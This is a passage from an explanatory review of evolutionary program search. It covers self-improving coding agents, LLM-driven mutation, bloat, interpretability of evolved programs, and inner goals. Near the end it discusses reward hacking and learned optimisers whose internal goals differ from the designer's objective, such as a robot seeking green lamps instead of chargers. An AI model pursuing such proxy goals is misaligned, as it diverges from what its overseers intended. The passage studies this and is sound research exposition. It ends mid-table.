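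| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 60 tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |

The Mendel system's first agent already did better on Polyglot than the Darwin system's best agent. Most of that difference must come from the language model.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed another limit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns the test logs into an instruction about what to improve. An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, but getting better at poetry probably wouldn't help it do so. A hyperagent therefore combines the code that does the task with the code that makes improvements, and can edit both. Some hyperagents evolved a lasting memory and records of past performance.

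On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system. They also got better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The improvement procedures they evolved on those two tasks then helped them produce better agents for a third, grading mathematics. That transfer is good evidence that the search improved its own method to some extent. But the tasks and language models were fixed, as was the way of choosing parents in the main experiments, and the paper explicitly doesn't claim unbounded or accelerating improvement.

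### When a model keeps writing the same program

All these coding agents depend on a language model to generate changes. If the model keeps generating the same ones, an archive can't supply much variety. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested for this repetition by removing selection. They gave a model a short program, asked for a changed version, and fed each new version back to the model for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so any tendency to return to the same programs had to come from the model and its prompt.

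The programs controlled an agent on a grid, in a small language with commands such as "if", "while", "turn left" and "is there a wall?". Gurkan and colleagues counted both the different programs and the different program structures, where structure ignores details such as whether the agent turned left or right. They ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 prompt versions and three starting programs, all with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a light, inexpensive model.

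In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so more than 93% of its mutations repeated an earlier structure. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Classical subtree mutation, by contrast, averaged about 270 different programs and 143 structures per chain.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the prompts 30 times each from the same starting program:

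| What the prompt asked for | Average number of programs | Average number of structures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| A slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first prompt, the model explored about as widely as classical mutation. The choice of model also mattered in a smaller test of seven models, where Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. That test had only one chain for each combination of model and prompt.

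The study shows that repetition is common, but it probably overstates the problem for full evolutionary systems. The prompt asked for a small mutation, so it is unsurprising that the model often returned the same structure. Classical mutation replaces a random branch, which is often a much larger change, so the comparison is partly between small steps and large ones. The model was also shown only the current program, whereas AlphaEvolve's prompts include several past programs. The language was tiny, and Gurkan and colleagues did not run the programs, so they can't tell whether the variety from classical mutation was useful. Still, their method takes little compute and can be used to compare prompts before starting a search that takes much more.

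### Opponents that keep improving

Kumar and colleagues kept selection but made it change over time. Their system, Digital Red Queen, evolves programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which two or more programs share a circular memory of about 8,000 instructions. A program wins by making its opponents crash, for example by writing an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to run. As in Tierra, programs can overwrite one another and themselves.

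In the first round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini evolves a program to beat a given opponent. In each later round, it evolves a new program to beat all the previous winners at once. Within a round, MAP-Elites keeps programs that differ in how much memory they use and how many processes they start. Performance dropped when Kumar and colleagues removed this variety.

The first experiment ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But on average, each evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9%, so most had become specialists against one opponent.

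In 96 series of rounds from different starting points, the winning programs became more general as the rounds went on, doing better against human-written programs they had never faced. They also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, although their code stayed just as varied. Training against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest produced 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

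This is almost the opposite of Gurkan and colleagues' result, in which the code itself became repetitive. The two studies used different languages and models, and only one had selection and an archive, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the contrast. In Core War, a changing objective kept the programs improving, but it led separate runs towards one general style of play rather than an ever wider range.

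The design causes part of the slowdown. The newest opponent is one of two in round 2 but one of ten in round 10, so each round changes the objective less than the one before.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and changing opponents more directly in *Beyond Static Evaluation*. They evolved programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a game in which two teams of three boats try to capture each other's flag. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the set of opponents, gives more weight to the hardest opponent, and retests promising programs over more games. The retests were necessary because scores from three games per opponent had almost no relation to scores from 20 to 40 games.

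With the same language model and 400 iterations each, FAMOU's programs won 61.7% of their games against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 34.2% for ShinkaEvolve and 31.2% for OpenEvolve. Against the five familiar benchmark opponents, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU (78.0% to about 74%). ShinkaEvolve's search had evidently fitted its programs to a fixed set of opponents. But FAMOU played many more games per iteration and differed from the other two systems in several ways, so changing opponents may not fully explain its advantage.

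### Why the searches level off

There are four main explanations for these plateaus: the environment is too simple, the objective is fixed, the variation is too narrow, or the search has had too little computation. Each implies that a different single change should restart progress.

Simple environments best explain why the older systems stalled. Avida ran out of functions to reward, and Tierra never had any task except copying. Enhanced POET comes closest to testing this explanation directly. With a richer way of drawing courses, its count of solved courses kept rising, though its other improvements may also have contributed. AdA plateaued despite having a large number of tasks, so quantity alone is not enough. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau both to limited variety in the tasks and to the size of the agent's network.

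The maze and FAMOU results are evidence that a fixed objective can hold a search back. But removing or changing the objective doesn't guarantee endless invention. Tierra had no fixed objective and still levelled off, and in Digital Red Queen the programs' behaviour converged even though the objective changed every round.

Narrow variation is unlikely to explain what happened in Tierra or Avida, because both used random mutation, which kept exploring in Gurkan and colleagues' chains. It is a more serious possibility for systems that rely on language models. When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make all the edits, progress on SWE-bench slowed early, whereas agents that had improved their own editing kept progressing for longer. The benchmark and the archive were the same, so the quality of the edits probably explains the difference. This doesn't show whether more varied edits would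 have helped, because the evolved agents may just have made fewer mistakes. About half of the full system's child agents could still edit code, compared with a third when the first agent did the editing.

The original POET's count flattened while the search was still running, so more computation would not have helped. For Digital Red Queen, the fitted trend suggests that behaviour would fully converge only after an exponentially growing number of rounds, so extra rounds would make less and less difference. Larger language models did not significantly improve results in its early trials either. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 cycles, which is too few to tell whether it has reached a plateau. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving.

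## Reading an evolved program

A successful run produces a program that nobody wrote, and people disagree about how much they can learn by reading it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), imagine a bank whose software recommends mortgage applications for approval. The software receives no information about race, but it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. Given ten equally good applications, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the software is a complicated neural network or a product of directed evolution, they write, it "may prove nearly impossible" to understand why. With a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the software was using applicants' past addresses in poor areas.

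This comparison confuses a search method with a form of program. Evolution can search for decision trees, and an evolved tree with six branches is as easy to read as any other six-branch tree. The claim is more plausible for the programs that a run usually produces, because selection depends on what a program returns, not on how clearly it is written.

### Seven useful nodes out of 23

Suppose a run with the target *x*² + *x* + 1 returns this program:

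((((*x* + 1)·*x* + *x*/*x*) + (*x* − *x*)·(*x*·*x* + 3)) + 2) − 2

It has 23 nodes and no error on the five fitness cases used earlier (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). It simplifies to (*x* + 1)·*x* + 1, which has seven nodes. One branch is multiplied by *x* − *x*, which is 0, so it contributes nothing. Adding 2 and then subtracting 2 has no effect, and protected division makes *x*/*x* equal to 1 for every *x*.

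Many programs are too complicated for algebra alone, so people also use knock-out tests. A knock-out test replaces part of a program with a constant and measures the error again. Replacing parts of this program with 0 gives the following results:

| Part replaced with 0 | Total error |
|---|---|
| (*x* − *x*)·(*x*·*x* + 3) | 0 |
| Either *x* in *x* − *x* | 11.25 |
| *x*/*x* | 5 |
| (*x* + 1)·*x* | 3 |
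| Either 2 | 10 |
| Both 2s | 0 |

If we replace each of the 23 nodes in turn, along with everything below it, the error stays at zero in only eight cases. By this test 15 nodes matter, although seven are enough for zero error. The two 2s seem essential because they cancel each other, so replacing only one changes the result. Each *x* in *x* − *x* also seems essential, because it keeps a useless branch at zero.

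Knock-outs can also make necessary code look useless. The program max(*x*·*x*, *x*·*x*) returns the larger of two identical values. Replacing either copy of *x*·*x* with 0 has no effect, but replacing both makes the program always return 0.

Keeping each harmless replacement before trying the next, and trying constants other than 0, reduces the 23 nodes to 13. Algebra can then remove the leftover "+ 0" and the two 2s.

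### Why evolved programs grow

Code such as (*x* − *x*)·(*x*·*x* + 3) is an intron, and introns are the main source of growth in evolved programs, according to *Going back to our roots*. Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. It has several proposed explanations, and more than one may be correct.

The oldest theory is that introns protect useful code from crossover. Suppose only ten nodes in a program affect its output. A random cut hits one of them half the time if the program has 20 nodes, but only a tenth of the time if it has 100. The longer program scores no better, but it passes on its working code intact more often. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* traces this theory to Andrew Singleton.

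Another explanation is removal bias. A child is most likely to keep its parent's fitness if the branch that crossover removes is inert. Inert branches tend to be small, because they are usually near the bottom of the tree, but the branch that replaces one can be any size. The children that keep their parent's fitness are therefore larger than the parent on average.

Crossover bias can make programs grow even without introns. Swapping branches doesn't change the total number of nodes, so two parents with 15 nodes each might have children with 3 and 27. Few useful programs have only three nodes, so selection tends to discard the small child and keep the large one.

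Finally, far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. We can always lengthen a program for *x*² + *x* + 1 by adding another "+ 2 − 2", but we can only shorten it so far. A search that moves among equally fit programs therefore drifts towards longer ones, as *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) explains.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites Walter Tackett's finding that growth is proportional to selection pressure, and that programs don't bloat when selection ignores fitness. Crossover alone is therefore not enough to cause bloat, but all four explanations also involve selection, so this finding doesn't help choose between them. A result cited in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*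 gives the protection theory some support, because removing introns in every generation made the search perform significantly worse. This is also a reason to simplify the winning program after the run instead of pruning the whole population during it.

Programs can grow quickly as they evolve. In 2000 William Langdon reported that, over the first 50 generations, program size grew in proportion to the number of generations raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5. In longer runs on a continuous problem, the power reached 2. Ten times as many generations produce programs about 32 times as large if the power is 1.5, and 100 times as large if it is 2.

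His later long-term experiments lasted up to 100,000 generations and produced some programs with more than 100 million nodes. The task was the six-input multiplexer, in which two inputs select which of the other four to return. It has 64 cases, so a table of 64 bits is a complete solution. Program size seemed to have a limit, but programs that large would be far too long for people to read.

*Avoiding the Bloat* also mentions frequent observations that the proportion of introns grows exponentially during a run. Such growth can last only for a while. If introns start at 10% of the code and their share doubles every ten generations, it reaches 80% after 30 generations and cannot double again.

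Bloat makes programs look more complicated than they are. Across five data sets, *On The Nature Of The Phenotype* found much smaller working programs inside large evolved trees after removing the code that had no effect.

### Thompson's circuit

An evolved design can also be hard to understand even without its unnecessary parts. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known example, a circuit evolved on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid, with its settings held in a string of 1,800 bits.

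The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasted 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought 100 such cells could not measure times so much longer than their own delays.

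The population had 50 circuits. The evaluator played ten half-second bursts of the two tones to each circuit in random order and measured the difference between its average output voltages for the two. Earlier attempts failed because they recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by generation 3,500 it seemed to distinguish the tones perfectly, although rare stray spikes continued until about generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

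Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, and left them fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells remained, and some of them had no connected path to the output. For most of these unconnected cells, fixing the output caused small faults, such as stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing one of them had a severe effect, even though no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

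Later tests showed that the unconnected cells are next to signals whose timing is critical, or on the paths of those signals, and slightly alter the delays. The tests also showed that all activity in the circuit stops while its input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The researchers guessed that a slowly changing electrical charge stores the duration, but they couldn't confirm it.

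The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. A different member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit did worse on another chip of the same type. It worked throughout the ten-degree temperature range that occurred during evolution but made errors outside it. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that relying on the quirks of one chip would lower its score.

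He had deliberately left out the restrictions that make ordinary circuits understandable, such as a clock and separate modules. Most evolved software has less freedom, since *x* + 1 means the same thing on every computer. But programs can still rely on quirks of their environment, as the simulated swimmers did when they gained energy from rounding errors in simulated time.

A partial analysis was enough to assess whether the circuit might suddenly start to fail after working for a long time, even though it did not explain how the circuit measures time. The circuit's logic returns to the same stable state whenever the input goes high, so faults are unlikely to build up.

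### Working through a larger program

For a program with hundreds of nodes or lines, a designer can combine these methods:

1. **Control size during the search.** The designer can set a maximum size, use size to break ties, or add a penalty for each node to the error. With a penalty of 0.01, the 23-node program above scores 0.23 and its seven-node equivalent 0.07, where lower is better. But if the penalty exceeds 0.5, the one-node program "1" beats the correct formula, despite an error of 3. Another method, operator equalisation, controls how many programs of each size the population contains, and it has produced runs with almost no bloat.
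2. **Simplify the winner.** The rules must match the evolved language. Ordinary algebra reduces *x*·*y*/*y* to *x*, but with protected division the program returns 1 when *y* is 0.
3. **Knock out parts.** The designer replaces parts with constants, keeps the harmless replacements, and tests with more cases than the search used.
4. **Trace what remains.** Recording the value of each part on every case shows which parts never change and which always agree with one another.
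5. **Test the explanation.** After working out what the program does, the designer predicts its output on new inputs. A wrong prediction means that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Knock-outs and traces show only how a program behaves on the test cases used. A branch that runs only when *x* is above 100 looks like an intron if *x* is between −1 and 1 in every case. Similarly, many of GenProg's bad patches passed their tests by deleting code that no test checked.

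Interactions between parts are harder to study. A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Knowing that a part is essential also doesn't show what it does. Removing a fuse turns off a lamp, but the fuse doesn't produce the light. Programmers usually give each part of a program its own job, whereas an evolved program may spread a job over many parts that also do other things.

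### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can fully automate this work. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program in a language that can express every computation, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. "Behaviour" here means the outputs that a program returns for its inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to facts about the program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.

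The proof uses Turing's result that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program returns 0 for every input. For any program *P*, we can write a new program that ignores its input, runs *P*, and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 for every input if *P* stops, and returns nothing if *P* runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result. No tool can find every intron in such a language either, because code placed after *P* is an intron if *P* never stops.

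Rice's theorem also applies to programs written by people, yet we can still prove properties of particular programs. A checker can also be useful if it sometimes returns "can't tell", as long as its other results are always correct.

The designer can avoid the problem by choosing a more restricted language. Two formulas that use only *x*, whole numbers, addition and multiplication are equivalent if they expand to the same polynomial. A program without loops and with six true-or-false inputs can be checked on all 64 cases. With 100 such inputs there are more than 10³⁰ cases, so a question can be impossible to answer in practice even when a method is guaranteed to answer it eventually.

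### Evolved programs that people can read

Many people use genetic programming because they want a result they can read. Symbolic regression returns a formula, and a scientist can check its units, see which variables it uses, and work out what happens at extreme values. Even a small neural network may have thousands of weights, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. An evolved program uses only operations that the designer chose, so each symbol at least has a known meaning.

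Yi Mei and colleagues reviewed this work in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence by Genetic Programming* (2022). They found that evolved models tend to be easier to interpret than neural networks because evolved models are made of symbols, although few researchers had explicitly aimed for interpretability until recently. Some researchers evolve models that are simple enough to read. Others explain a neural network by evolving a simple program that imitates it. But the review also covers attempts to explain evolved models with simpler ones, so symbols alone evidently don't make a model clear.

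The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example could require a formula with at most 20 nodes. If the formula used past addresses, the auditor would see them in it. The auditor might still miss that another variable, such as length of employment, was closely related to race, but a decision tree would have the same weakness.

Mathematicians have also learned from evolved code. FunSearch wrote a program that constructed an object useful for building large cap sets. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that the object's coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the object unchanged. They then searched only for constructions with this kind of symmetry, which made larger cases manageable, and raised the best known lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

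This is good evidence that an evolved program can teach experts something, but the conditions were favourable. FunSearch evolved a single short function, and the readers were specialists who knew what kinds of pattern to look for. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Nikodym construction was harder to use, and mathematicians had to simplify it by hand.

### Bred networks and trained networks

Evolution can even produce neural networks with a clearer structure than gradient descent does. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network generated each image by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Nobody set a target image. A visitor chose one or more parents from 15 images, and the site produced altered versions of the parents' networks.

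One of the bred networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers. They then took a second network with the same layout and random starting weights, and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical.

Every unit inside such a network also has a value for each pixel, so researchers can display each unit as an image. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones. Different units corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the images from the layers before the output were a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final picture.

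Changing a single weight in the bred network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing any single weight in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's structure a "unified factored representation", meaning that it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

The detailed comparison covers only three images. Picbreeder's visitors could also abandon one idea for another whenever a mutation produced something interesting. This favours networks in which small changes have effects that make sense to people, which most fitness functions don't reward. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed objective to produce disorder too, so their result is evidence for open-ended search guided by people, not for evolution in general. Gradient descent doesn't always produce disorder.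 *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) acknowledges that some trained networks learn simple structures that apply across their whole task.

Clear structure may also help networks retain what they have learned. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to alter part of a pattern and then restore it, and measured how much the rest of the pattern deteriorated. It deteriorated much less in networks with a unified factored representation, provided that the changes were compatible with their structure. It also deteriorated less in new networks trained with an additional loss to copy this structure, which suggests that the benefit comes from the structure and doesn't require breeding. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes another such loss, based on the regular patterns inside Picbreeder networks.

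### Code written by language models

A program written by a language model usually looks much more readable than an evolved tree because it has meaningful names, separate functions and comments. The model often adds a short description of each change. But names and comments don't affect the output, so selection doesn't favour accurate ones. When the cache policy lost the code that limited it to 120 entries, a comment such as "keep the 120 best entries" would have become false without anyone editing it. Knock-outs and traces are a useful check because they don't depend on the comments.

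Code can also leave out much of what determines a program's behaviour. For example, the agents evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine consist of readable Python code, but they call a language model, and the Python code doesn't determine the model's responses.

Someone who wants to know how a search reached its answer may also have thousands of programs to compare. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers as the participants explored a ShinkaEvolve run. Even with only 50 programs, participants complained that there was too much information and that little of it explained what the programs were doing. Two of them found the model's descriptions of its changes most helpful, but the interface made these easy to miss.

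EvoMaestro is an interface designed to solve this problem. It shows the whole run as a circular family tree, groups programs by the reasoning behind them, and highlights those that score at least 15% better than their parents. A language model summarises the strategies tried so far, explains individual programs, and adds notes to particular lines. The user can also suggest a change, merge two programs, ban one from becoming a parent, or pause the search.

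In the main test, 12 people spent 25 minutes on a task with EvoMaestro and 25 minutes on a task with ShinkaEvolve's own interface. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding at 6.2 on average with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the other interface. Their median rating for mental workload was 3.08 with EvoMaestro, compared with 4.25. The language model's explanations were the highest-rated feature, at 6.42.

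These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the programs, not whether they were right. Liang and colleagues warn that the explanations may be plausible but wrong, and such explanations could also raise the ratings. The designers also ran the test themselves, with a small group that included three people from the earlier interviews.

A longer demonstration shows how reading can help. One of EvoMaestro's designers spent about 16 hours over seven days evolving a program to route traffic in a computing cluster. Each program had up to 50 seconds to run, but he noticed that the best ones were stopping after 20 seconds or less. He told the model to make the programs keep searching until just before the time limit, which raised the best score from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging another program's method into the best one then raised it to 45,000, and the final score was 45,800. There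 was no matching run without his help, so we don't know how much of this improvement the search would have made by itself. The run produced just over 200 programs, and Liang and colleagues have not shown that the interface would still work with thousands.

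## Finding out what an evolved agent pursues

An agent chooses actions in situations nobody has tested, so a list of what it does in familiar ones is of limited use. It would help to know what outcome, if any, the agent acts to bring about.

Suppose a designer wants a robot that keeps its battery charged anywhere in a building. The fitness function counts how often the robot reaches a charger in 1,000 simulated rooms. If every simulated charger has a green lamp above it, the search may select a robot that acts to get close to green lamps. Being close to a green lamp is then the robot's internal goal, an outcome it represents and acts to bring about.

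Reward hacking comes from a mismatch between what the designer wants and what the fitness function measures. In this example the fitness function measures the right thing, but the robot's internal goal differs from it. Counting charger visits more strictly would not reveal this mismatch, because in these rooms every robot that reaches the lamp also reaches the charger.

### Organisms do not aim at fitness

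The distinction comes from evolutionary biology. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They explain that natural selection cannot fit an individual organism's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. It can only make some inherited traits more common than others.

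Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* uses the example of taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. People today have the same taste buds, although calories are plentiful and overeating can harm health. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would refuse a cookie unless they were starving. People like sugar because that taste helped their ancestors reproduce, though it can now have the opposite effect.

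Evolved programs are in a similar position. The fitness function determines which programs the search copies, but it is usually not part of the programs themselves, and a program may have no access to its own score.

The slogan can mislead because an organism can execute an adaptation and pursue a goal at the same time. A chess program executes instructions, and those instructions make it choose the move with the best estimated result. Hunger is an adaptation, and it can lead someone to plan a trip to the shops. Tooby and Cosmides rule out only the assumption that any goal an organism pursues must be fitness.

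### Agents that inherited their goals

In most evolved agents, nobody knows where to look for a goal. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, avoided this problem by giving each agent a separate component for its goal. Their agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each had two neural networks. The agent inherited an evaluation network, which turned its perceptions into a number rating its situation and stayed the same for life. For the action network, which chose one of four moves, the agent inherited only the starting weights, and learning then changed them.

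*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the evaluation network as a set of innate goals and desires. At each step, the agent scored its situation and compared the score with the previous one. Learning made the agent's last move more likely in similar situations if the score had risen, for instance from 0.4 to 0.6 after a move north, and less likely if it had fallen.

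This learning rule did not use the number of offspring or even the amount of food eaten, so an agent that inherited a high rating for predators would have learned to approach them. There was also no fitness function. Agents reproduced when they had stored enough energy, so such ratings tended to disappear along with the agents that had them.

Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, those with only learning lasted almost as long, and those with only evolution died out much sooner.

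They also examined the genes connected with approaching food. Early in a run, the genes that rated food as good were nearly the same in every agent, which suggests that selection was removing harmful changes to them. The genes for the starting weights of the action network varied more. Later the pattern reversed. By then agents were born with a tendency to approach food and no longer had to learn it, so changes to the rating genes did less harm.

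Inspecting an agent from late in such a run might therefore reveal a goal that no longer had much influence on its behaviour, because the reflex that the goal once helped agents learn had largely replaced it.

The original paper gave no significance tests and left out many settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

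| Version | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together again did best, but they beat learning alone by only about 60 steps. Evolution alone did slightly worse than random movement. Runs of 2,000 steps may be too short for useful evaluation networks to evolve, so these figures are weak evidence about the value of evolved goals.

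Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of weighted if-then rules, which raised average survival to 1,277 steps and might be easier to interpret. But even their neural evaluation network has only one layer, with 28 inputs and one output, so 28 weights describe everything the agent is born to value, and few evolved agents have goals that are this easy to inspect.

### Rewards that differ from fitness

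A learning agent usually gets a reward that its designer has matched to the task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward would give an agent the highest fitness over its lifetime. If *h* is the history of an agent that learns with reward function *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, the best reward function is

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises the average of *F*(*h*),

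where the average covers many environments.

In their first experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved hunger for one step and added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, and this one gave the highest fitness:

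| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included such a penalty. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and 0.04 worked best. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but it then ate too seldom.

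The second experiment put food in two closed boxes. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped, and an open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This small difference led agents to learn to open boxes before any food appeared. When it did, they could collect it immediately, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn how.

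*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a more extreme case. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and each time the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could not see a worm until reaching it. It planned its moves with a learned model of the world, which was built on the false assumption that the agent's current observation contained everything relevant.

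| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

With a reward only for eating, the agent usually got stuck, because its model kept predicting worms in places where it had found them before. The best reward was

0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second part is worth about 0.49 if *c* is 2 and 0.97 if *c* is 50. The agent therefore earned most of its reward for doing things it had not done recently, which made it check the corridors systematically.

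These rewards compensated for the agents' limitations, such as short lives and a poor model of the world. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time and an adequate view of a stable world could learn the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. But limited agents can do better with a different reward, so even a perfect search for the fittest agent would produce the gap between reward and fitness.

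Singh and colleagues searched almost exhaustively through sets of reward functions they had designed, so their experiments show which rewards selection would favour, but not which ones an evolutionary search would find. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) provides some evidence about what such a search can find, reporting that genetic programming found reward functions that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward did.

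A reward function is also not necessarily an internal goal. The agents in the box experiment learned a table of how well each action tended to turn out in each situation. After learning, they could have followed the table without receiving any reward or representing an open box as a goal. The worm-eating agent is a better example of an internal goal because it used its model to predict the results of its actions and chose those with the highest expected reward.

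### When a search produces an optimiser

Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered when a search would produce such agents in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a program an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The worm-eating agent is an optimiser by this definition, though people built its planning procedure. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with cases in which a search discovers the planning procedure as well.

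They expected this to be more likely when the agent faces many different situations. Suppose a search has a total effort *P* to spend and there are *N* kinds of situation. It can spend *f*(*x*) on finding a program with an internal optimiser of strength *x*, which helps in every situation. It spends the rest on separate improvements for each kind. Average performance is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

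If *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best value of *x* is 1 for two kinds of situation and 5 for ten. For twenty kinds, the best value is 10, which uses all the effort. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *f*(*x*) for a real search.

The designer's other choices also affect whether planning evolves. A preference for short programs favours it, because one short route-finding procedure can work in any maze, while storing 20 moves for each of 1,000 mazes takes 20,000 entries. A strict time limit works against it, because with four possible moves at each step, a program that compared every sequence of ten moves would have to check more than a million. The primitive set must also be able to express a planning procedure, and the intermediate programs on some path to it must score reasonably well.

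One objection is that many evolved agents have only reflexes and no goal to find. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. The prisoner's dilemma strategies that Axelrod and Forrest evolved were tables of replies, and the programs in Tierra could copy themselves without representing a copy as an outcome.

The objection is probably right about most agents evolved so far, but reflexes can also fail in new situations. The designer of a reflex-based agent should ask which features of a situation trigger which actions, rather than what the agent is trying to achieve. The objection is less convincing for coding agents that contain a language model, because the model can write a plan and follow it. Any goals the model has may come mainly from its training, though, since systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve only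 the code around it.

### Two goals with the same record

Three robots could have perfect scores in the rooms with the green lamps. One acts to reach chargers, another acts to reach green lamps, and the third has no goal and moves towards whichever side looks greener. Testing a robot in more rooms like these, however many, would give no reason to prefer one of these explanations of its behaviour over the others.

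Different rooms can separate them:

| Test room | Charger goal | Lamp goal | Green reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
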